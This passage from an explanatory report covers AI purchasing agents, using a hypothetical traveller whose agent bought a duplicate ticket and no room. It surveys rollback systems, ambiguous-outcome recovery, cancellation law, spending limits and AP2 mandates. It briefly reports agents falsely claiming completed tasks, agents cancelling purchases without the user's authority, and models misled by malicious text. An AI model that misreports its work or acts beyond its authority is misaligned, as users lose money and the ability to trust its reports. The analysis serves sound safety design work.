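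The researchers ran 45 workflows that each contained a risky combination of this sort. Without protection, all 45 combinations took effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that Cordon can detect, which makes its perfect score less surprising. Cordon undid changes to files and other state on the agent's side in about 4 milliseconds, but after a request leaves the outbox, it can only record the request and help with compensation.

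The table shows what each design would probably do if it recognised that Maya had no room. The table assumes the agent kept its original order, the flight was cancellable, and somebody had labelled the ticket irreversible.

| System | What the agent has bought by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Flight and tickets | The model's plan cancels what it can |
| RAC | Flight and tickets | It looks for an alternative, then compensates everything in its log |
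| Atomix | Flight | It cancels the flight and discards the ticket order |
| Cordon | Nothing | It discards both orders |

Cordon has the best result here because the agent could learn that the hotels were full just by searching. If a search had shown a free room, all three orders would have waited in the outbox. A staged order doesn't reserve anything, so the room could then have sold out while Cordon was releasing the other two.

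*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) sets a broader goal by defining an agent's whole task as a transaction that commits only if it meets all its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for its effects "to ensure that no invalid side effects remain". The paper tested this only on data analysis, where undoing a step means discarding a failed attempt's files. On 104 tasks, its agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same model. This is good evidence that isolating failed attempts improves data analysis, but it doesn't show whether the approach would help an agent recover money from an airline.

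Rollback is still rare in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in 27. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, but its searches targeted topics such as rollback, so it probably doesn't understate their share.

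### When nobody knows what happened

All of these systems work best when the agent knows which steps took effect, but after a timeout it may not know whether there is anything to undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent should choose between checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and handing the task to a person.

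Their method keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. After Maya's first ticket order timed out, the list would have had three entries: the order never took effect, it succeeded, or it was still in a queue. A safety check, which the researchers call a shield, rejects any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate order, in any of these situations, however unlikely. The method uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining actions.

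Maya's agent could therefore retry only with a valid idempotency key from the first order. Without one, it would have to check her orders, wait until any delay limit published by the seller has passed, or ask her what to do. In the meantime, it can continue with anything that doesn't depend on whether the first order went through, such as searching for a room. It may report the task as complete only if that would be true in every situation it hasn't ruled out, including any in which a delayed request has yet to take effect.

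Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planning program could help models make these choices. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each faced 29 simulated cases, once with the program's recommended next action and once without it. The shield checked every action in both conditions. The models reached a certified safe completion in 30 of 58 runs with the recommendation and 9 of 58 without it. In each of those 9 cases, the same model also succeeded with the recommendation.

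With the shield's recommendation, the models proposed 123 unsafe actions, compared with 317 without it. They wrongly reported that they had finished 76 times, compared with 218.

The result doesn't show that elaborate planning is necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods, two of which used fixed rules, each completed 28 of 37 cases. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees over one set of rules but took roughly 70 times as long to choose its actions. Recommendations from simple rules might have helped the models just as much, but the researchers didn't test that.

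The simulation also gave the planner a complete list of the ways each request could turn out, including the possible delays. Maya's agent wouldn't have such a list, because real ticket sellers don't publish anything similar. If the list left out a possibility, such as a two-hour delay during a busy sale, the shield could approve an unsafe retry. The cases were new to the models, but the researchers had used the same types of task while developing the planner. No real seller took part, and the simulation recorded a handover without modelling what the person then did.

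Even with this help, 28 of the 58 runs ended without a certified completion. Some of those cases had no safe solution, and when that happens, leaving the matter open is better than guessing.

### When the compensation goes wrong

A cancellation is also sent over a network, so it can fail in the same ways as an order. If the agent doesn't receive a reply, it can usually repeat the cancellation safely as long as the request identifies one particular booking, because the airline can cancel that booking only once. A request to "refund $380" is riskier because if the seller processes it twice, Maya may lose both tickets, including the one she needs.

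A compensation can also fail if it arrives before the step it is meant to undo has committed. Suppose that after the first timeout, Maya's agent abandons the ticket and sends a cancellation. The seller's system replies that no such order exists, because the order is still in the queue. The agent records that there is nothing to cancel, but a minute later the order goes through and Maya has a ticket. The seller's system could prevent this only if the order and the cancellation carried the same identifier and the system kept a record of the cancellation.

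The published procedure for RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error to the user. If the ticket seller refused a refund, RAC would stop without cancelling the flight. Maya could still cancel it herself, but only if she read the report before the 24 hours ran out. It would be safer to attempt every independent compensation and then report the ones that failed.

Compensation can't undo every effect. If the agent has emailed a colleague that Maya will be at the conference, the colleague may book a trip to meet her. The agent can send a correction but can't cancel the colleague's flight.

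### Cancelling is a new legal act

Unlike a database rollback, which needs no outside agreement, a cancellation is another dealing with the seller, and its effect depends on what Maya is entitled to do.

If the contract or a regulation gives the principal a right to cancel, using it ends her obligation, apart from any agreed fee. Otherwise, her cancellation message is only a request. If the seller accepts it, they form a second agreement that ends the first. If the seller refuses, she is still bound and may be in breach if she doesn't pay.

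The wording of a cancellation may matter for the duplicate ticket, because Maya's best argument is that the second order was a repeat or a mistake. If the agent automatically asks the seller to "cancel my second order, less your usual fee", it treats the order as valid, and the seller could use the message as evidence that Maya considered herself bound. The agent should instead call the order an error and ask for a full refund.

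The agent also needs authority to cancel. Maya told it to book a trip but didn't say what to do if part of the trip fell through. A human assistant might reasonably think she would want the $620 back before the deadline. But she might prefer to keep the flight and stay with a friend, or pay $480 for a room.

If the agent cancels without asking, the airline will probably be entitled to treat the cancellation as hers, for the same reasons that it could treat the purchase as hers. The airline doesn't have to sell the seat back at the old price. If the fare has risen to $700, the unwanted cancellation costs her $80. The agent can usually avoid this by telling her at once that it found no room, and by cancelling near the end of the 24 hours only if she has agreed in advance or replies in time.

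## Limits and approvals set before the agent commits

Maya set limits of $1,500 for the trip and $450 for the room. Her agent kept to both, but she still ended up with two conference tickets and no room. A different limit could have blocked the second ticket automatically, and she could have learned that the room was missing if the agent had asked for her approval before buying the flight.

### Which limits would have stopped the second ticket

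The table shows how some common limits apply just before the agent retries the ticket order. The agent has bought the $620 flight, and its first $380 order for the ticket has timed out. This assumes the software counts an order as soon as the agent sends it.

| Limit | Does it block the second ticket? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 in total | No | The total would be $1,380 |
| $650 per purchase | No | Each order is for $380 |
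| Approved sellers only | No | Both orders go to the same seller |
| Permission expires after an hour | No | The retry follows within seconds |
| $1,050 until the agent books a room | Yes | The total would be $1,380 |
| $400 on conference tickets | Yes | Two tickets cost $760 |
| One conference ticket | Yes | This would be the second |
| A payment token that works only once | Yes, if the retry uses the same token | The seller can charge it only once |

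The $1,500 cap fails because it includes $450 for the hotel. Until the agent books a room, it could mistakenly spend that money on something else. The $1,050 limit prevents this by setting the room money aside.

These results would change if the software counted only confirmed purchases. After the timeout, it would have recorded one flight and no tickets, so a second order would seem to bring Maya's spending to $1,000 and her tickets to one. Every spending and quantity limit in the table would allow that second order.

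But if unconfirmed orders count toward the limit and the first order never reached the seller, Maya has no ticket and the limit stops her agent from placing a new order. The agent can safely retry with the original idempotency key, since that isn't a new order. Without a key, the software should free up the allowance only after confirming that the first order can't take effect. If it can't confirm that, it has to ask Maya.

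Which system enforces the limit also matters. An instruction such as "buy only one" depends on the model following it, and even a model that follows it can't count a retry that a programming library sends automatically. The wallet and the seller are better placed to catch such a retry, because it needs a payment from the wallet and a ticket from the seller. But the ticket seller can't enforce a cap on the whole trip, because it doesn't know what the flight cost.

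Payment tokens can carry limits too. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the tokens in OpenAI's earlier checkout worked only for specific merchants and amounts. If the network also lets a seller charge a token only once, the token works much like an idempotency key. In the late commit described earlier, the retry would use up the token at 10:00:45, so payment for the first order would fail when that order left the queue at 10:01:30. Software that requests a new token for every attempt loses this protection.

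### When the seller checks the agent's authority

A limit can also fail because the seller checks it too early. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check an agent's authority when they accept a request from those that check it when the request takes effect. If Maya's permission to buy a ticket expires at 10:01:00, while the first order is still in the queue, only the second kind of service would detect that it has expired.

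| Time | What happens | If the seller checks on acceptance | If the seller checks at commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The order enters the queue | The permission is valid, so the order passes | No check yet |
| 10:01:00 | The permission expires | No effect on this order | No effect yet |
| 10:01:30 | The order leaves the queue | Maya gets a ticket and pays $380 | The seller rejects the order |

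The same difference arises if Maya presses a stop button at 10:00:50. A seller that checks only when it accepts an order will still complete hers. Zhu and colleagues point out that the buyer's software can't guarantee the cancellation of a request the seller has already accepted, unless the seller provides a way to cancel it.

A check at commit could also make retries safe without an idempotency key. Li proved that no checking rule can guarantee exactly one ticket when nobody knows how long a request can remain in progress. The buyer can limit that delay by choosing an expiry time that the seller enforces at commit. Maya's agent could wait until 10:01:00, allow time for any completed order to appear in the seller's records, and check once. If it found nothing, it could order again with a new permission.

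Checking at commit also helps enforce quantity limits. If Maya is limited to one ticket and two single-ticket orders arrive before she has any, a check at acceptance may let both through. A check at commit stops whichever order reaches that stage second, as long as the seller's system checks and updates the count in one indivisible step.

The drawback is that a delay can make a valid order fail. If tickets for a popular event have just gone on sale, Maya's order might wait 20 minutes in a queue and fail because her permission expired. A longer expiry time would avoid this, but the agent would have to wait longer before it could safely retry.

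### How the Agent Payments Protocol records permission

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for showing sellers and payment companies what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its passwordless login standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the donation as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing its payment specifications.

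AP2 records permission in mandates, digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current core specification, defines two types. A checkout mandate covers the purchase and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies, including the "credential provider", which holds the user's card details and is often a wallet. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

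| Mandate | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Maya | The ticket seller | Which items and sellers she allows |
| Open payment | Maya | The wallet and other payment companies | Her limits on matters such as amount, card and date |
| Closed checkout | Maya if she is present, otherwise her agent | The ticket seller | Permission to buy this exact cart |
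| Closed payment | Maya if she is present, otherwise her agent | The wallet and other payment companies | Permission to pay this amount for that cart |

**If Maya is present**, the purchase needs only closed mandates:

1. The ticket seller signs a checkout for one ticket at $380.
2. A screen shows Maya the cart and the payment, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The software behind the screen signs both closed mandates for her.
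4. Her agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, which compares the mandate with the cart and takes payment.
6. The seller and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

If Maya is absent, she has to sign open mandates in advance. The agent first tells her what it understands she wants, and she confirms it. When the agent later finds a suitable ticket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The seller and the wallet then check that the purchase meets her conditions. If the seller can't tell, it can require her to come back and approve the purchase.

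Ordinary code, rather than an AI model, has to run the approval screen and make these checks. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this is because nobody can currently prevent malicious text from misleading a model, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 lets the agent's provider sign Maya's mandate with the provider's own key after showing it to her, instead of using a separate credential that signs for her. This is simpler to set up, but if she later disagrees with the provider about what she asked for, the main evidence will be a document that the provider signed.

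### Whether a mandate for one ticket stops the second

An open checkout mandate can list acceptable items and a quantity for each. The cart has to match the mandate exactly, so a mandate for one ticket would block a cart containing two. But Maya's agent placed two separate orders for one ticket each, and both carts would match.

A different rule is supposed to stop the second order. An agent that has presented an open mandate may not present it again until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. A timeout produces no receipt, so an agent that follows AP2 can't use the mandate for a new order. This prevents a duplicate even if the first order commits late. But if the first order was lost, Maya has no ticket and her agent has no permission to buy one. AP2 defines four error codes for rejected mandates but doesn't specify what to do when no receipt arrives.

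The rule also depends heavily on the agent's own software. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It suggests putting the agent's signing key behind ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing. This check would help only if the code still had a record of the first order after a crash.

An expiry time gives limited protection, because a late commit could still take effect after the mandate has expired. AP2 recommends making open mandates as short-lived as the task allows, and its example, for a pair of sneakers, lasts an hour. But merchants check a mandate when they receive it, and AP2 contains no instruction to check it again when an order leaves a queue.

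A cap on the whole trip is also hard to express. AP2's budget limit only covers repeated use of a single payment mandate, and each open payment mandate has to refer to a particular open checkout mandate. A list of items can't be split across several checkouts. Maya would therefore need a separate pair of mandates for each purchase, and she would have to divide the $1,500 herself, perhaps into caps of $650 for the flight, $400 for the ticket and $450 for the room.

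If she could use one broad pair instead, with a budget of $1,500 and a maximum of three purchases, it would permit what went wrong, because the flight and the two tickets are three purchases totaling $1,380. A refund might not restore her budget. AP2's budget rule adds each approved payment to the total, with no mention of subtracting refunds. If the seller refunded one ticket, her real spending would fall to $1,000, but the recorded total could stay at $1,380 and block the $450 room.

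AP2's published code samples use mock payment companies, so they can't show how well any of this prevents duplicates in real shops.

### "Buy the flight only if a room is held"

Maya's main problem was that her agent bought a flight without securing a room. AP2's standard conditions cover sellers, items, amounts, dates and payment methods, but none makes one seller's sale depend on another's.

Developers can add new conditions to a mandate, such as requiring the airline to see a signed receipt from a hotel before it sells the flight. If the airline's software didn't recognise the condition, AP2 would require it to refuse the mandate, so the agent couldn't buy the flight by accident. But airlines would need a reason to support the condition and a way to verify hotels' signatures. A receipt also wouldn't prove that the hotel booking still existed.

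It would be easier to withhold permission for the flight until the room is booked. Ordinary code in the agent's software could keep the flight mandate locked until the hotel's receipt arrived, or Maya could refuse to sign for the flight until she had seen the hotel booking. Neither method requires the airline's cooperation. The room should have free cancellation in case the flight is then unavailable.

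ChatGPT Wallet, which people can already use, takes the simpler approach of asking for approval before every purchase. The table compares it with AP2.

| | AP2, user present | AP2, user absent | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Maya approves | The exact cart and payment | Conditions for a future purchase | The items, total and card |
| Limit on the whole trip | She adds up the purchases herself | She divides the budget among mandates | She adds up the purchases herself |
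| "Flight only if a room is held" | She refuses the flight until she has a room | No standard condition, but the agent's software can wait | She refuses the flight until she has a room |
| After the hotel search fails | The flight and tickets stand | The flight and tickets stand, and the room mandate stays open until it expires | The flight and tickets stand |

If OpenAI replaces these approvals with limits set in advance, the Wallet will have the same problem as AP2, because none of the planned limits that Constantin reported would make one purchase depend on another.

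Neither scheme reverses anything after a partial failure. AP2's two types of mandate cover buying and paying, not cancelling, and the merchant handles returns for Wallet purchases. An unused AP2 mandate can also stay active after the user abandons the task. Suppose Maya gives up on the trip and cancels the flight, but forgets about the open mandate for the room. The next day her agent finds a nonrefundable room for $440 and books it. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage active mandates. An agent should also offer to revoke the remaining mandates as soon as part of a task fails.

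### What mandates add to the record

Mandates would still help in a dispute. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that dispute processes need to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates and receipts would provide much of that evidence. In Maya's case, they would help the airline, because they would show that she authorised the flight and that the agent stayed within her limits.

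Banks may eventually see some of this information. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give companies involved in a payment a way to find out what the consumer had authorised.

### What an approval request should show

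A user who is asked for approval can catch problems that nobody thought to set a limit for, but only if the request shows them. For a single purchase, a screen showing the correct item, price and card may be enough. For a task with several steps, the user also needs to know the total commitment, what the agent can't undo and what is still unconfirmed.

| Moment | Request that covers one purchase | Request that covers the whole task |
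|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | Flight, $620. | Flight, $620, nonrefundable after 24 hours. You still need a conference ticket ($380) and a room. No hotel has a room for $450 or less. |
| Before the retry | One conference ticket, $380. | Your first ticket order is unconfirmed and may still go through. Ordering again could leave you with two tickets for $760 and only $120 for a room. |

Maya would probably have approved both requests in the middle column and refused both in the right-hand one. The agent has to search for a room before it can write the better request for the flight. That search would have been useful even if nobody had read the request.

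Adding more approvers doesn't fix an uninformative screen. Three people approved Citibank's $894 million payment, and all three misunderstood the same boxes.

The best time for an agent to ask for approval is after it has reserved everything it can cancel for free and before it takes the first step it can't undo. If Maya's agent could get a cancellable room and a free hold on the flight, it could then ask her once about the whole $1,450 trip. If it asked before searching, she might approve a trip that wasn't possible. If it asked about the room after buying the flight, she would already have committed $620.

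The agent should ask the principal for approval again only if something important changes, such as when the price rises or the agent can't tell whether an order went through. It should give her a deadline and explain what will happen if she doesn't reply. If a fare hold runs out while she is asleep, the safer default is usually to let it lapse, even though the fare may be higher in the morning.

### How carefully people review agents' requests

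People may miss a mistake even when an agent shows them its plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use AI agents for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Involving users helped in some conditions, but people too easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. Booking the flight first, then the ticket, then the room is a very plausible plan, but that order cost Maya money.

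Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has approved the last 20 requests without a problem is probably less likely to read the next one closely.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

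Watching the agent works reasonably well for code, because a programmer can often reverse a bad change, but less well for a nonrefundable ticket, which the agent can buy before the user has time to react. None of these studies measured how carefully people review real purchases made with their own money, and people might well check a $620 charge more carefully than a request to edit a file.

### Whether approval of every purchase will last

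Wagman argues that approval of every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that always needs it is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Users would instead approve an instruction, and the agent would decide when a purchase met it. Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects agents to ask consumers to approve most purchases at first, while people learn to trust them.

There is a good case for reserving approvals for irreversible steps. If an agent books a room with free cancellation, Maya can correct a mistake later at no cost, so asking her first gains little. Before it buys a nonrefundable flight, a few seconds of her attention might save her $620. Asking less often should also make her more likely to read each request.

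Wagman's position is closer to this than it first seems. Wagman's proposed mandates would include the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for consulting the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Under that rule, Maya's agent would have had to ask before buying the flight. If the conference ticket was also nonrefundable, the agent would have had to ask before the retry too, provided the software treated the retry as a new purchase.

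The rule depends on the agent knowing which purchases are refundable, and an incorrect label can remove the protection, as the mislabelled emails in the Atomix tests showed. The cheapest fares and rooms are often nonrefundable, so a frequent traveller might still face many requests. A threshold could reduce them. For example, Maya might let the agent risk a total of $50 on unrecoverable purchases without asking. If the limit applied to each purchase separately, the agent could lose $50 several times over.

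Requiring approval for every purchase still makes sense while agents report duplicated orders as completed tasks. As agents become more reliable, it seems reasonable to drop approvals for reversible steps first.

### How limits and approvals affect the user's rights

If a purchase goes through despite exceeding the user's limit, the user's legal position depends partly on whether the seller could read that limit. A hotel that takes an ordinary $480 booking can probably hold Maya to it under apparent authority, despite her private $450 limit. If the booking request had stated the limit in a form the hotel's system could read, the hotel would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $480. The Future of Privacy Forum lists protocols that communicate the limits of an agent's authority among the ways providers can manage risk.

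A readable limit would also help Maya if a court treated the agent as her tool. Apparent authority might then be irrelevant, but the limit would be evidence that the hotel had reason to know of a mistake.

AP2 would give Maya only part of this benefit. It puts the $450 cap in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so the hotel might never see the cap. The wallet should refuse to pay $480, which would probably stop the booking. If the wallet let the payment through by mistake, she would have a stronger complaint against the wallet than against the hotel.

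The quantity limit is more useful against a seller because it appears in the checkout mandate. If a ticket seller received two orders under the same open mandate, and that mandate allowed only one ticket, the seller would have good reason to see the second order as a duplicate. This would strengthen Maya's argument that she made only one contract, or that the seller should have noticed her mistake. Two orders under separate mandates would suggest that she wanted two tickets.

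Disclosing a price limit can cost the user money. If a hotel normally charges $410 but can see that Maya will pay $450, it may quote her $450. AP2 reduces this risk by letting the agent reveal only the conditions that each company needs to check. This protects her bargaining position, but sellers then know less about what she authorised. A quantity limit doesn't have this drawback, since knowing that she doesn't want two tickets doesn't let a seller charge more for one.

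Approvals can weaken some of the user's rights. If Maya saw and approved a clear request for a second ticket, she had a chance to prevent the error, so she couldn't use the right section 10 of UETA gives individuals to get out of a contract.

The effect of advance approval is less certain. Maya might have signed a mandate for one ticket hours before the retry and had no chance to stop the retry. She could argue that the earlier approval didn't give her a chance to correct this error, but the right probably doesn't cover her own agent's errors anyway.

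The separate rule on security procedures could help her more. If she and the seller had agreed to use AP2, its checks might count as a security procedure. Suppose her mandate allowed one ticket, a software error changed the cart to two, and the seller failed to compare the cart with the mandate. She could avoid the effect of the error because her side had followed the procedure and the seller had not. If her agent had broken AP2's rule by reusing the mandate after a timeout, she would lose that argument.
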